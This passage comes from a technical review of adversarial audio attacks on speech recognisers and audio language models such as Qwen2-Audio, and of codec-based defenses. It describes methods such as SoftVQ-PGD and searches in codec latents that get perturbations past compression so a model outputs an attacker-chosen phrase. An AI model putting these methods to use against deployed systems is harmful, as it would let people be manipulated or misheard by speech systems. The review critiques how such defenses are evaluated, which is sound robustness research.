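To explain the difference, the researchers measured how much each codec changed the waveform. The constant-rate codecs changed it much more than variable-rate MP3 and AAC did, so the identity function approximates them less well. The researchers also think uneven bit allocation shifts the decoded audio in time relative to the original. They suggest aligning the two with dynamic time warping, which stretches one signal to match another, or replacing the identity function with a better approximation.

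The distance from the identity is a convincing explanation, but it depends less on whether the bit rate is constant or variable than the researchers imply. They chose one setting per codec, the one that best balanced accuracy on ordinary speech against accuracy under a weak one-step attack. For constant-rate MP3 and AAC, that setting compressed the audio severely, to 24 and 15 kilobits per second. The variable-rate settings were so mild that accuracy on ordinary speech hardly changed. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks only at these settings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bit-rate mode from that of the severity of the compression. Constant-rate MP3 at 128 kilobits per second might well have been as easy to attack as the variable-rate version.

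The time-shift explanation is weaker, at least for MP3, because the delay a given encoder adds should be about the same in both modes.

Attacks that can only query the system gave roughly the opposite result. FAKEBOB, the query attack from *Who is Real Bob?*, estimates a gradient from the scores of 50 slightly noisy copies of the recording. Including the codec in the queries reduced accuracy from 76.4% to 23.1% with constant-rate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% with constant-rate MP3. With the variable-rate versions, including the codec raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that a variable bit rate makes the scores fluctuate, which disrupts the gradient estimate, and they conclude that it makes codecs more resistant to adaptive query attacks.

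But an attacker does not have to adapt to the codec. A FAKEBOB attack that ignored it reduced accuracy to 34.6% with variable-rate AAC and 32.0% with variable-rate MP3. If the attacker uses whichever attack works better, adaptive or not, neither bitrate mode is consistently the better defense. Accuracy is higher with variable-rate AAC than with constant-rate AAC (34.6% against 23.1%), but lower with variable-rate MP3 than with constant-rate MP3 (32.0% against 54.2%).

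Adapting to constant-rate AAC helped FAKEBOB a great deal, even though it had to estimate its gradient from noisy scores. Useful directions through the codec therefore existed, but the white-box attack didn't find them with the identity gradient.

### How a neural codec works

Neural codecs differ from the identity function even more than low-rate MP3 does. In a neural codec, an encoder network turns each short stretch of audio into a vector, a quantizer replaces the vector with entries (codewords) from learned lists (codebooks), and a decoder network generates audio from the codewords. The file contains only the codewords' positions in their codebooks.

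A single codebook fine enough for good speech would be impractically large, so most neural codecs use residual vector quantization, which applies N smaller codebooks in turn. In the notation of Prescott and colleagues, with E for the encoder and G for the decoder, the steps are

r₁ = E(x)

q_k = the codeword in codebook k that is nearest to r_k

r_(k+1) = r_k − q_k

x̂ = G(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)

Each codebook after the first encodes the residual left by the previous ones. Suppose the encoder's output is the vector (2.3, −0.8). The nearest codeword in the first codebook is (2, −1), which leaves a residual of (0.3, 0.2). The nearest codeword in the second is (0.25, 0.25), which leaves (0.05, −0.05). With N = 2 codebooks, the decoder receives the sum of the two codewords, (2.25, −0.75). A third codebook would bring this sum closer to the encoder's output.

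The depth N therefore sets both the quality and the bit rate. Meta's EnCodec has 1,024 codewords per codebook, so each choice of codeword takes 10 bits. It chooses 75 codewords per second from each codebook, which comes to 4.5 kilobits per second for six codebooks.

Choosing the nearest codeword blocks gradients for the same reason rounding does. If an attacker moves the encoder's output from (2.3, −0.8) to (2.31, −0.8), the nearest codewords stay the same, so the decoded audio doesn't change.

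The identity gradient gets around this for ordinary rounding, but it may fail here for the same reason as with mel inversion. The decoder generates new audio, whose samples don't necessarily line up with the original's.

### Neural codecs in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Prescott and colleagues compared three neural codecs with MP3 and Opus. The neural codecs were EnCodec, the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) and Mimi, the codec that the research lab Kyutai built for its speech model Moshi. Each codec processed speech from LibriSpeech before it reached the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. All the codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second except MP3, whose lowest rate is 8.

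Their attacks were untargeted PGD with perturbation limits of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02 of the recording's peak, or −60, −46 and −34 dB. The non-adaptive version ignored the codec. The adaptive version used the identity gradient for the whole codec and averaged over slightly noisy copies of the audio.

An initial check showed that the damage came from the structure of the perturbation rather than its size. Random noise at −34 dB raised Whisper's word error rate only from 5.3% to 6.1%, while a PGD perturbation with the same limit raised it to 95.5%.

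The table shows the WER with each codec. The row without a codec gives the ordinary attack at all three levels.

| Codec | Whisper, non-adaptive, −60 dB | Whisper, adaptive, −46 dB | Whisper, adaptive, −34 dB | wav2vec 2.0, non-adaptive, −60 dB | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive, −46 dB | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive, −34 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% | 95.5% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 34.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 30.1% |
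| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 13.5% |

In the non-adaptive test, MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's WER. On wav2vec 2.0, which already resisted the attack better, they caused more errors than they prevented. The neural codecs helped both recognisers. Part of their advantage is that they damage speech less at these low bit rates. Clean audio scores 4.64 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality. The attacked recordings scored 2.5 to 3.4 after the neural codecs and 1.4 to 1.5 after MP3 and Opus.

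Prescott and colleagues also varied the depth from 2 to 32 codebooks. In the non-adaptive tests, an intermediate depth often gave the lowest WER. The codec garbled the speech when it used very few codebooks and reproduced the perturbation along with the words when it used many. A defender could use these results to choose a depth.

### An adaptive attack that did less harm

The results in the adaptive columns seem to favor neural codecs even more strongly. At −46 dB, Whisper's WER was about 7% with each of the three, compared with 59.2% with MP3.

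These figures are implausibly good, because the adaptive attacker knew about the codec and had a limit five times as large, yet did less damage to Whisper than the non-adaptive attacker did at −60 dB. With EnCodec, the WER was 7.1% under the adaptive attack and 10.5% under the non-adaptive one. The adaptive tests used only half of the 1,000 recordings, but chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% intervals don't overlap for any of the three codecs. On wav2vec 2.0, the extra knowledge and the larger limit made almost no difference.

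A perturbation that stays within 0.001 also stays within 0.005, so the adaptive attacker could have done better by submitting the non-adaptive perturbations unchanged. Because the attack's search missed these better perturbations, its result is weak evidence of what the codecs can withstand.

Prescott and colleagues found the same problem in the loss, which improved only modestly when attacks used the identity gradient, even at the larger limits. The overall pattern stayed the same when they varied the number of noisy copies, the amount of noise and the number of steps in smaller trials on 50 recordings. This suggests that the gradient has a consistent error, which averaging can't remove.

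### Softening the choice of codeword

Their remedy, which they call SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the choice of one codeword with a weighted average of all of them. The weight of codeword e_j in codebook k depends on its distance from the residual:

w_j = exp(−|r_k − e_j|² / τ) / Σ_l exp(−|r_k − e_l|² / τ)

The quantizer's output is then Σ_j w_j · e_j, and the next codebook receives what remains after subtracting it. At a high temperature τ, many codewords contribute, while near zero almost all the weight goes to the nearest one, as in the real codec.

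A codebook with two codewords, 0 and 1, shows why this helps. The real quantizer turns residuals of 0.40 and 0.45 both into 0, so the attacker can't tell that raising the residual from 0.40 to 0.45 was useful. At a temperature of 0.1, the softened quantizer turns 0.40 into 0.12 and 0.45 into 0.27. The output now rises as the residual approaches the boundary at 0.5, so the attacker can use the derivative to work out which way to push the residual.

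The attack lowers τ steadily from about 1 to 0.1 over its 100 steps, so the softened codec becomes more like the real one. Gradients also pass through the encoder and decoder. The identity gradient had skipped both, even though they are ordinary networks with usable derivatives. Prescott and colleagues then tested the finished perturbations on the real codec.

At −46 dB, SoftVQ-PGD produced much higher WERs at shallow and intermediate depths than either of the other attacks. It also largely removed the apparent best depth, as the WER tended to fall or level off with more codebooks, except for DAC with Whisper. A defender who had picked an intermediate depth from the non-adaptive results would have tuned the codec to one attack.

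Shallow codecs may be weak defenses because each codeword carries so much of the speech. An attacker who knows how to push a residual over a boundary in the first codebook can change the decoded sound a lot.

SoftVQ-PGD is probably not the strongest possible attack on these codecs. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, and they say their results are not worst-case estimates. The attack also uses the softened codec in both the forward and backward passes. Using the real codec in the forward pass, as ordinary BPDA does, might make the attack stronger.

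The experiment also doesn't show which part of the change mattered most. An attacker could keep the true gradients of the encoder and decoder and use the identity only for the codeword choice, which is how developers commonly train such codecs. Prescott and colleagues didn't test this version. It might have worked nearly as well as the softened one, which would mean that the approximate gradient failed because it skipped the encoder and decoder, not because it approximated the quantizer crudely.

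### The same difficulty with images

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with image codecs. They attacked an image classifier through several codecs and tried three gradients for the backward pass: the codec's own, the identity, and that of a U-Net, an image-to-image network they had trained to imitate the codec. JPEG has no useful gradient of its own, so they used a smoothed version of JPEG. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255.

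| Image codec | No attack | Attack ignores codec | Codec's own gradient | Identity gradient | U-Net gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |

Hyperprior, a neural codec, appeared perfectly robust to attacks that used its own gradient, but attacks that used a substitute gradient did far better. The U-Net gradient reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, and the identity gradient also worked well, though it does poorly on neural audio codecs. On HiFiC and CRDR, the codec's own gradient worked better than either substitute. No gradient was best for every codec, so an evaluator who tries only one may badly overestimate a codec's robustness.

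Räber and colleagues argue that some codecs are nevertheless hard to attack for a better reason than gradient masking. HiFiC and the high-realism setting of CRDR generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so that the decoded picture looks natural. In a longer, 400-step attack, the classifier's accuracy was 19.2% with CRDR's high-realism setting and 7.7% with its low-realism setting.

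Part of that gap comes from ordinary accuracy, which was 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low realism without an attack. Even so, the classifier kept 31% of its ordinary accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism. Around the adversarial images, the loss was about equally jagged at the two settings, so realism doesn't seem to add gradient masking. But the loss at both settings was roughly six times as jagged as for the classifier alone, so some masking may remain in both. The protection was also limited, since quadrupling the pixel limit cut accuracy at high realism to 1.3%.

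### Testing the attack before trusting the defense

Most of these failures would have shown up in simple checks, which follow from what an attack is trying to compute. For an untargeted attack with limit ε and correct transcript y, the goal is

L(ε) = the largest value of ℓ(g(x + δ), y) with |δ|∞ ≤ ε

An attack finds some δ within the limit, and the loss at that δ is a lower bound on L(ε). L(ε) can't fall as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed before is still allowed. It also can't be lower than the loss from the non-adaptive perturbation, which is one of the candidates. If the measured losses break either rule by more than chance allows, the search has failed. WER follows the loss only loosely, so an evaluator should look at both.

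The most basic check is whether the loss rises during an untargeted attack or falls during a targeted one. The evaluator should measure the loss through the real codec, because progress against a softened codec can disappear when the real one is restored. A useful control is to replace the gradient with random numbers and see whether the attack does any worse. When Räber and colleagues did this for Hyperprior, the classifier's accuracy after 400 steps was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% using the true gradient, so the true gradient gave the search little or no guidance.

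A larger perturbation limit should also help the attacker. With Hyperprior's own gradient, raising the limit from 2 to 16 brightness steps lowered accuracy only from 79.1% to 77.8%, while accuracy with JPEG and CRDR collapsed. In a milder case from the speaker recognition tests, including average smoothing or downsampling in SirenAttack, a query attack, didn't help at the usual limit. At ten times that limit, it lowered accuracy from 42.9% and 53.3%, respectively, to zero.

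A flawed attack can still pass this check. The identity attack on EnCodec got stronger as the limit grew, with Whisper's WER rising from 7.1% to 11.2% and then 24.7%. Only the comparison with the non-adaptive attack revealed the problem.

Comparing the adaptive attack with the non-adaptive one takes little extra work, since most papers on defenses run the non-adaptive attack anyway. Evaluators can also start the adaptive search from the non-adaptive perturbation and keep whichever version is more effective on each recording, which ensures that the adaptive attack is at least as strong as the non-adaptive one.

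Attacks also need enough iterations. At the 4-step pixel limit, the classifier's accuracy with high-realism CRDR was 36.1% after 10 iterations, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Stopping after 10 would have made the codec appear nearly twice as robust as it did after 400. The small drop between 100 and 400 suggests that running this attack for longer would have reduced accuracy little further.

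Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate this kind of debugging. They classify failures of gradient attacks by their effect on the optimisation, propose six indicators to detect them, and give a procedure for applying the matching fixes. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas.

The Opus results from Prescott and colleagues still need this treatment. Their adaptive attack at −46 dB did barely more harm than the non-adaptive one at −60 dB, which had given a WER of 19.2%. Whisper's WER with Opus did rise steadily with the limit, from 21.9% to 32.6% and 55.1%, as it should if the attack works. SoftVQ-PGD works on a neural codec's learned codebooks, so it can't be applied to Opus without changes. Testing whether Opus is really that much harder to attack than MP3 would take a different differentiable approximation of the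 codec, perhaps a network trained to imitate it.

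## Perturbations placed in the part of the signal that codecs keep

A better gradient helps an attacker find a perturbation that survives a codec, but the perturbation's location in the signal also matters. If δ occupies the same frequencies and moments as speech, a codec can't discard it without risking damage to the speech. Similarly, a filter can't remove a perturbation that lies in its passband.

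### A waveform attack that EnCodec stopped

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked the audio language model Qwen2-Audio with short noises that made it respond with a chosen phrase. They wanted the noises to work through a loudspeaker, so they averaged the optimisation over random time shifts, background noise and missing frequency bands. They then processed one noise, aimed at the phrase "Hey Qwen", in ways that the optimisation had not included.

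The noise always worked without processing, but never after EnCodec compression at 1.5, 3, 6 or 12 kilobits per second. At 24 kilobits per second, the original file worked half the time, while a phone recording of the noise played through a laptop speaker failed at every rate. Noise reduction at full strength was less effective, and the original file worked 70% of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues called EnCodec "the most effective defense technique" against their attack.

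The partial failure at 24 kilobits per second fits Prescott and colleagues' non-adaptive tests, in which codecs with many codebooks reproduced the perturbation along with the words. But these percentages come from ten sampled responses to a single noise, and the attack did not account for EnCodec. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker could adapt. Their own noises failed when shifted in time, and they fixed this by including shifts in the optimisation. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which attacks speech language models, also reports that lossy compression weakens its perturbations and that adaptive attackers may overcome this.

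### Searching inside a codec

Roh and colleagues used EnCodec to build the perturbation. Instead of changing the samples, the attack adds a small change u to the vectors z that EnCodec's encoder produces, then passes the result straight to the decoder D. Skipping the codebooks keeps the gradient usable. The objective is

minimise E_b[ℓ(C_b(D(z + u)), t)], subject to |u|∞ ≤ ε

Here C_b is the Opus codec at bit rate b, and E_b is the average over rates of 16, 24, 32, 64 and 128 kilobits per second. This is EOT with the bit rate as the random setting, and the attack draws one rate each time a step includes Opus. The limit ε applies to the vectors, so it can't be compared with a limit on samples. The attack produces an ordinary audio file, and the target model doesn't need to use EnCodec.

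To test whether the vectors made a difference, Roh and colleagues ran a second attack that changed the waveform directly, using the same optimiser, number of steps (1,000) and averaging over bit rates. They matched the two attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB and tried both on 50 speech clips with Qwen2-Audio. They counted an attack as successful if the chosen phrase appeared word for word in the model's output.

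| Codec and bit rate (kilobits per second) | Search in EnCodec's vectors | Search in the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 24 | 44% | 18% |
| Opus, 32 | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 64 to 192 | 80–88% | 22–26% |
| MP3, 32 | 8% | 10% |
| MP3, 64 to 192 | 74–90% | 22–24% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 | 2% | 0% |

Neither attack was trained on MP3 or AAC. Roh and colleagues conclude that a perturbation's robustness to codecs comes from where the attack searches for it rather than from the training.

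The table supports a narrower conclusion, that searching in the vectors found far more perturbations that worked. The waveform perturbations that worked don't seem to have been any more fragile. The waveform attack's success rate hardly changes between 64 and 192 kilobits per second. A codec alters speech very little at 192, so the attack's 26% success rate there is probably close to its rate without compression, which Roh and colleagues don't report. The attack on the vectors succeeded 88% of the time both without compression and through Opus at 192. When the bitrate dropped from 192 to 32, its successes fell from 44 clips to 25, while those of the waveform attack fell from 13 to 8, so each attack kept about 60% of its successes.

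The waveform search may have needed more steps. Sadasivan and colleagues allowed 5,000 and reached 100% on the same model without compression, though their noises played alone, with no speech to override.

A codec's vectors can also help an attacker even when the audio is not compressed. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a network to alter the vectors of DAC, another neural codec. On single spoken commands, it produced the chosen wrong word 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a 50-step waveform attack. But a similar network that altered the waveform did better, at 93.6%.

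### Where the energy lies

Roh and colleagues attribute their result to the frequencies of the perturbations. The attack on the vectors put 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. Most of this difference comes from EnCodec's decoder, since even random changes to the vectors put about 92% of their energy below 4 kHz. Optimising the changes raised the share below 400 Hz from about 21% to 42%.

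They also compared the shape of each perturbation before and after Opus compression at 16 kilobits per second, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for unrelated ones. For both attacks, the similarity was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz. Opus therefore changes the two kinds of perturbation by about the same amount within a frequency band, so any advantage of one attack over the other has to come from how much energy it puts in each band.

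That advantage looks too small to explain the gap in success. Removing everything above 4 kHz would reduce the waveform perturbation's energy by 30%, or about 1.5 dB, and the other perturbation's by about 0.5 dB. Opus can keep those frequencies at 128 kilobits per second, yet the gap was 62 percentage points. A waveform attack restricted to low frequencies would test the explanation. Yakura and Sakuma restricted their attack to 1–4 kHz in 2018, but Roh and colleagues report no such comparison.

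A good position in the signal is also not enough by itself, and a codec evidently doesn't preserve a perturbation just because a codec's decoder produced it. On 40 music clips, Roh and colleagues repeated the attack on the vectors without including Opus in the optimisation. It worked on every clip without compression and on none at 16, 24 or 32 kilobits per second. When the optimisation averaged over bit rates, the attack succeeded on 17.5%, 40% and 60% of clips at those three settings, but failed on one clip without compression.

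A perturbation's loudness also affects whether it survives compression. Roh and colleagues repeated the attack with the vectors of Mimi and DAC on 19 music clips. Without compression, both versions worked on seven clips. After Opus compression at 24 kilobits per second, the Mimi version still worked on seven and the DAC version on two. The researchers attribute the difference to the codecs, but the Mimi perturbation was also much louder. On average, it had about four times the power of the music as Mimi reproduced it, while the DAC perturbation had about 4%.

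### Why AAC resisted

AAC blocked almost every attack on speech for Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. It was much less effective for Qwen2.5-Omni, where 54% to 66% of attacks on the same 50 speech clips succeeded, compared with 82% without compression. Attacks on music succeeded 60% to 89% of the time on all three models at 96 kilobits per second and above.

Roh and colleagues suggest that AAC's rounding, which is guided by a model of hearing, does the most damage between 1 and 2.5 kHz, where EnCodec's decoder concentrates its changes. They argue that loud bass in music raises the masking threshold, and that AAC preserves the part of the perturbation below that threshold.

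A higher masking threshold permits coarser rounding, which should make a perturbation more likely to be destroyed, so the argument about music has the threshold's effect reversed. Most of these perturbations also survived MP3 compression, which uses a model of hearing too.

Their own measurements point to something other than rounding. They compared two changes in the model's internal description of the audio, written h:

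R = |h(AAC(x′)) − h(x′)| / |h(x′) − h(x)|

In this ratio, x′ is the attacked recording, the numerator is the change AAC caused, and the denominator is the change the attack caused. For speech on Qwen2-Audio, R was 0.141 at 64 kilobits per second and 0.103 at 96, 128 and 192. Higher bit rates allow finer rounding, which should have kept lowering R. A cause that doesn't depend on the bit rate, such as a slight delay or a loss of bandwidth, would fit these values better, but Roh and colleagues don't test for one.

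AAC moved the model's description of the sound only about a tenth as far as the attack had (measured by R), but the attack's success rate still fell from 88% to 2%. The perturbations were strong, but they seem to have been easily disrupted by a change that wasn't used in training them. An attacker could add AAC to the codecs averaged over during training.

### How far the result reaches

At 5.8 dB, the perturbation has about a quarter of the speech's power. Halving the limit on the vectors reduced success on the speech clips from 88% to 58% without compression, and from 50% to 22% through Opus at 32 kilobits per second. The attacker also needs full access to the model's gradients. Perturbations made for one of the three models didn't work on the other two, so the results don't show that an outsider could attack a commercial system whose parameters are secret.

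In 2018, Carlini and Wagner described adversarial examples that survived MP3 compression. Roh and colleagues overlook this when they write that "no existing attack has demonstrated robustness to codec compression". They still provide much stronger evidence than the 2018 paper, since they report success rates by codec, bit rate and model.

### Speech sent over calls

Telephone and internet calls are a harder test than compressing a file. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, lists the codec, static, packet loss and uneven delays among the things that can damage a perturbation on a telephone line. It ranks surviving a telephone call above surviving MP3. Of the 18 attacks in its main comparison, only one was tested over the telephone network.

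*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an untargeted attack that adds no new sound. It splits speech into components and deletes the faintest, on the theory that recognisers rely on details that people don't need. A codec can remove sound that an attacker has added, but it can't restore the deleted components.

Abdullah and colleagues took recordings that had already fooled a recogniser, sent them over a mobile network to a phone, and transcribed them again. Many still caused errors, but the results varied with the recogniser and with how the attack split the speech. Attacks that deleted individual frequencies generally survived transmission better than attacks that deleted components derived from the recording itself, though the opposite was true for Facebook's Wit recogniser.

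Abdullah and colleagues report no error rate for unaltered speech sent over a mobile call, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the call. Some of the recognition errors may have come from the call alone, since it changed the waveform nearly three times as much as one version of the attack did (a mean squared error of 0.0181 against 0.0067).

In *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues tried to stop automated surveillance from identifying the topic of an internet call. They computed a three-second perturbation against DeepSpeech that could be repeated under any speech, then added it to recorded debates and sent them through four calling services. The optimisation didn't include any of the services' processing. The study included a comparison with ordinary noise.

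The figures show how many of the ten main topics a text analyser still found in DeepSpeech's transcript, so a lower figure means a more effective perturbation. The last column gives the range for two kinds of random noise.

| Where they measured | Adversarial perturbation | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 10% | 36–38% |
| After Skype | 20.3% | 32–42% |
| After Zoom | 18.8% | 28–30% |
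| After Slack | 18.1% | 33–34% |
| After Google Meet | 23.1% | 30–35% |

The adversarial perturbation partly survived the call, even though it started with only about 2% of the speech's power. Mathov and colleagues suspect that lossy compression removed some of it. Before the call, the perturbation hid at least 26 percentage points more of the topics than random noise did. This advantage fell to 9–11 points after Zoom and 7–11 points after Google Meet.

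The perturbation's generality may help explain why it partially survived. The same three seconds had to work under many voices and sentences, so they could not depend on the exact samples of one recording, as Carlini and Wagner's quietest examples do.

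## How much audio quality the adaptive attacks gave up

Most of the adaptive attacks eventually got past the transformation, so the remaining argument for these defenses is that they forced the attacker to make the perturbation louder. The table shows how much louder in the studies that report relative loudness. All the attacks targeted DeepSpeech. The figures for Yang and colleagues are for Common Voice, the dataset that Hussain and colleagues also used.

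| Transformation | Study | Added level | Amplitude ratio | Final relative loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint random noise | Carlini and Wagner | about 10 dB | 3.2 | about −21 dB |
| MP3 | Carlini and Wagner | about 15 dB | 5.6 | about −16 dB |
| Average smoothing | Yang and colleagues | 10.5 dB | 3.4 | −25.1 dB |
| Median smoothing | Yang and colleagues | 12.2 dB | 4.1 | −23.4 dB |
| Resampling through 8 kHz | Yang and colleagues | 14.7 dB | 5.5 | −20.9 dB |
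| Rounding, step of 256 | Yang and colleagues | 26.2 dB | 20 | −9.5 dB |
| Shelf filters | Hussain and colleagues | 1.2 dB | 1.1 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding, step of 1,024 | Hussain and colleagues | 8.6 dB | 2.7 | −36.7 dB |
| Resampling through 6 kHz | Hussain and colleagues | 12.6 dB | 4.3 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | Hussain and colleagues | 28.6 dB | 27 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | Hussain and colleagues | 30.2 dB | 32 | −15.1 dB |

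Only 31% of the attacks on mel inversion produced the target phrase after the transformation, so its 30 dB bought a partial success.

Each team measured the increase from its own starting point, and those starting points differ by as much as the increase attributed to MP3. Against DeepSpeech with no defense, much the same attack averaged −31 dB for Carlini and Wagner, −36 dB for Yang and colleagues and −45 dB for Hussain and colleagues. The length of the target phrase accounts for only about 0.1 dB per character, so it can't explain much of this difference. Part of the reason may be that the teams minimised different things. Yang and colleagues' objective, as printed, penalises the perturbation's energy and sets no limit on its peak, whereas Hussain and colleagues limited the peak and dropped the energy penalty. An attack limited only by its peak can spread the perturbation evenly over the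 whole recording.

For resampling, the two teams' adaptive attacks raised the perturbation level by fairly similar amounts, 14.7 and 12.6 dB. But Hussain and colleagues' final perturbations were almost 12 dB quieter than the other team's, even though their resampling removed more of the spectrum and their attacker also had to fool the recogniser when the audio wasn't resampled.

### Two prices for rounding

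The two figures for rounding are much further apart. Hussain and colleagues used a rounding step four times as coarse, yet getting past it took 8.6 dB, compared with 26.2 dB for the finer step.

The likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues restricted the perturbation to whole multiples of the rounding step. Hussain and colleagues' perturbations had a mean peak of 215, about a fifth of their step, so that restriction would have ruled them out. Where the speech is loud enough to cross several steps, a change of that size still moves about 21% of the samples past the midpoint between two rounding levels, or up to 13,000 samples in a four-second clip.

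This is an inference from the two methods, since neither team tried the other's. The remaining differences don't clearly support or undermine it. Hussain and colleagues had the harder goal of fooling a detector, but they reached the target after rounding in only 81% of cases, compared with 100% for Yang and colleagues. If the inference is right, most of the 26 dB is due to a clumsy attack. The same could be true of any other row in the table, because an experiment can only measure how loud a particular attack had to be.

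### Loud and noticeable are different things

Relative loudness reflects only the perturbation's peak, so it ignores duration and masking. Qin and colleagues replaced it with a penalty based on masking:

(1/K) · Σₖ max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0)

Here p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θₓ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording at that frequency, both in decibels. K is the number of frequencies. The attack computes this penalty for each short stretch of audio. Any part of the perturbation below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however strong it is. The final stage of the attack does not limit the perturbation's peak.

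Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, show that a power measure can mislead badly when an attacker uses masking. They attacked a recogniser built with the SpeechBrain toolkit, once with an ordinary energy penalty and once with a masking penalty. The signal-to-noise ratio was 22.7 dB for the ordinary attack and 7.1 dB for the masked one, so the masked perturbation had about 37 times the energy. Yet listeners called 36% of the masked recordings clean, compared with 14% of the ordinary ones, and ranked the masked version best of four for quality.

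The signal-to-noise ratio measures how much power the attacker added. Roh and colleagues' 5.8 dB is therefore useful for comparing two attacks, but it can't be placed in the table above, and it doesn't show how the result sounds. PESQ's designers meant it for speech that a telephone network or codec has degraded. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how much of the speech listeners would understand. It is nearly useless here because Ettenhofer and colleagues' participants transcribed every version correctly, including the ones that almost everybody heard as noisy.

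Loudness works better for comparing perturbations of the same kind than for comparing different kinds. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) added several types of sound to 30 speech recordings and collected human scores. For plain noise, the scores improved steadily as the noise got quieter. The paper attacks speaker recognition, but this part of the work only concerns what people hear. For music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) takes 10-second clips from 1,000 tracks, applies six types of perturbation at various settings, and compares existing measures with listeners' ratings of the resulting 18,000 pairs. It concludes that the field needs a measure closer to human judgment.

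An attacker can also target a neural network trained to predict audio quality, which weakens the case for using one to measure the quality lost. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes small perturbations that make such a network's scores inconsistent.

### Where the thresholds came from

The adaptive studies judge their results against two reference levels, and neither began as a limit on what people can hear.

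Carlini and Wagner describe their average result, −31 dB, as roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, citing a signal-processing textbook. Hussain and colleagues use this comparison to evaluate their defense, describing perturbations of 500 units, at −29.4 dB, as "more audible" than the noise of a quiet room. They call the perturbations that got past the simple transformations inaudible, although the ones for resampling were only 3.3 dB quieter than the 500-unit perturbations.

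Yang and colleagues describe perturbations between −15 and −45 dB as tolerable to human ears and attribute this range to Carlini and Wagner. In Carlini and Wagner's paper, the range is the 95% interval for the loudness of the perturbations their attack produced. It doesn't measure what listeners would tolerate. The perturbations that survived rounding are too loud even by this generous standard.

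The perturbations that got past mel inversion and LPC measured −15.1 and −16.7 dB. Hussain and colleagues consider them clearly audible and count this in favour of the defense. Both levels fall within the range that Yang and colleagues treat as tolerable, so by that standard the attacks would be successful. Both teams relied on the decibel figures for these judgments.

### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person listened to 20 items on headphones, could replay them, and wasn't told the study's purpose. Ettenhofer's team asked 25 colleagues and friends, about two thirds of them on headphones, whether recordings contained unusual noise, artifacts or manipulations. The table shows how often listeners reported a problem. "Room-robust"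 attacks averaged over simulated rooms.

| Recording | Qin and colleagues | Ettenhofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 18% |
| Ordinary attack | 66% | 86% |
| Masked attack | 23% | 64% |
| Room-robust attack | 100% | 98% |
| Room-robust and masked attack | 83% | 94% |

The ordinary attack, which has no defense to overcome, is Carlini and Wagner's or close to it. Listeners reported noise in it in at least two thirds of their answers. So the adaptive attacks in the first table mostly made an already audible perturbation more audible.

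The studies disagree about the masked attack. In Qin and colleagues' study, the 23% rate did not differ significantly from the rate for untouched recordings. Their attack first found a quiet perturbation and then moved it under the masking threshold, while Ettenhofer and colleagues optimised everything at once and had much more energy to hide. The wording given to listeners probably mattered too, because mentioning manipulations prompts people to listen for them.

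Listeners' answers also depended on the question and on the other recordings in the test. When Qin and colleagues played the masked version next to the original and asked which sounded more natural, people picked the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether the two were identical, they said yes 76% of the time, compared with 85% when both were the same file. The 19% for original recordings comes from the main study, and it fell to 6% when the other items were the much noisier room-robust ones.

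*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) questions whether Mechanical Turk studies can show that a perturbation is inaudible, since researchers can't control the participants' hearing or equipment. It argues that testing inaudibility calls for a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. Its own online study tests only whether the attacked audio remains plausible.

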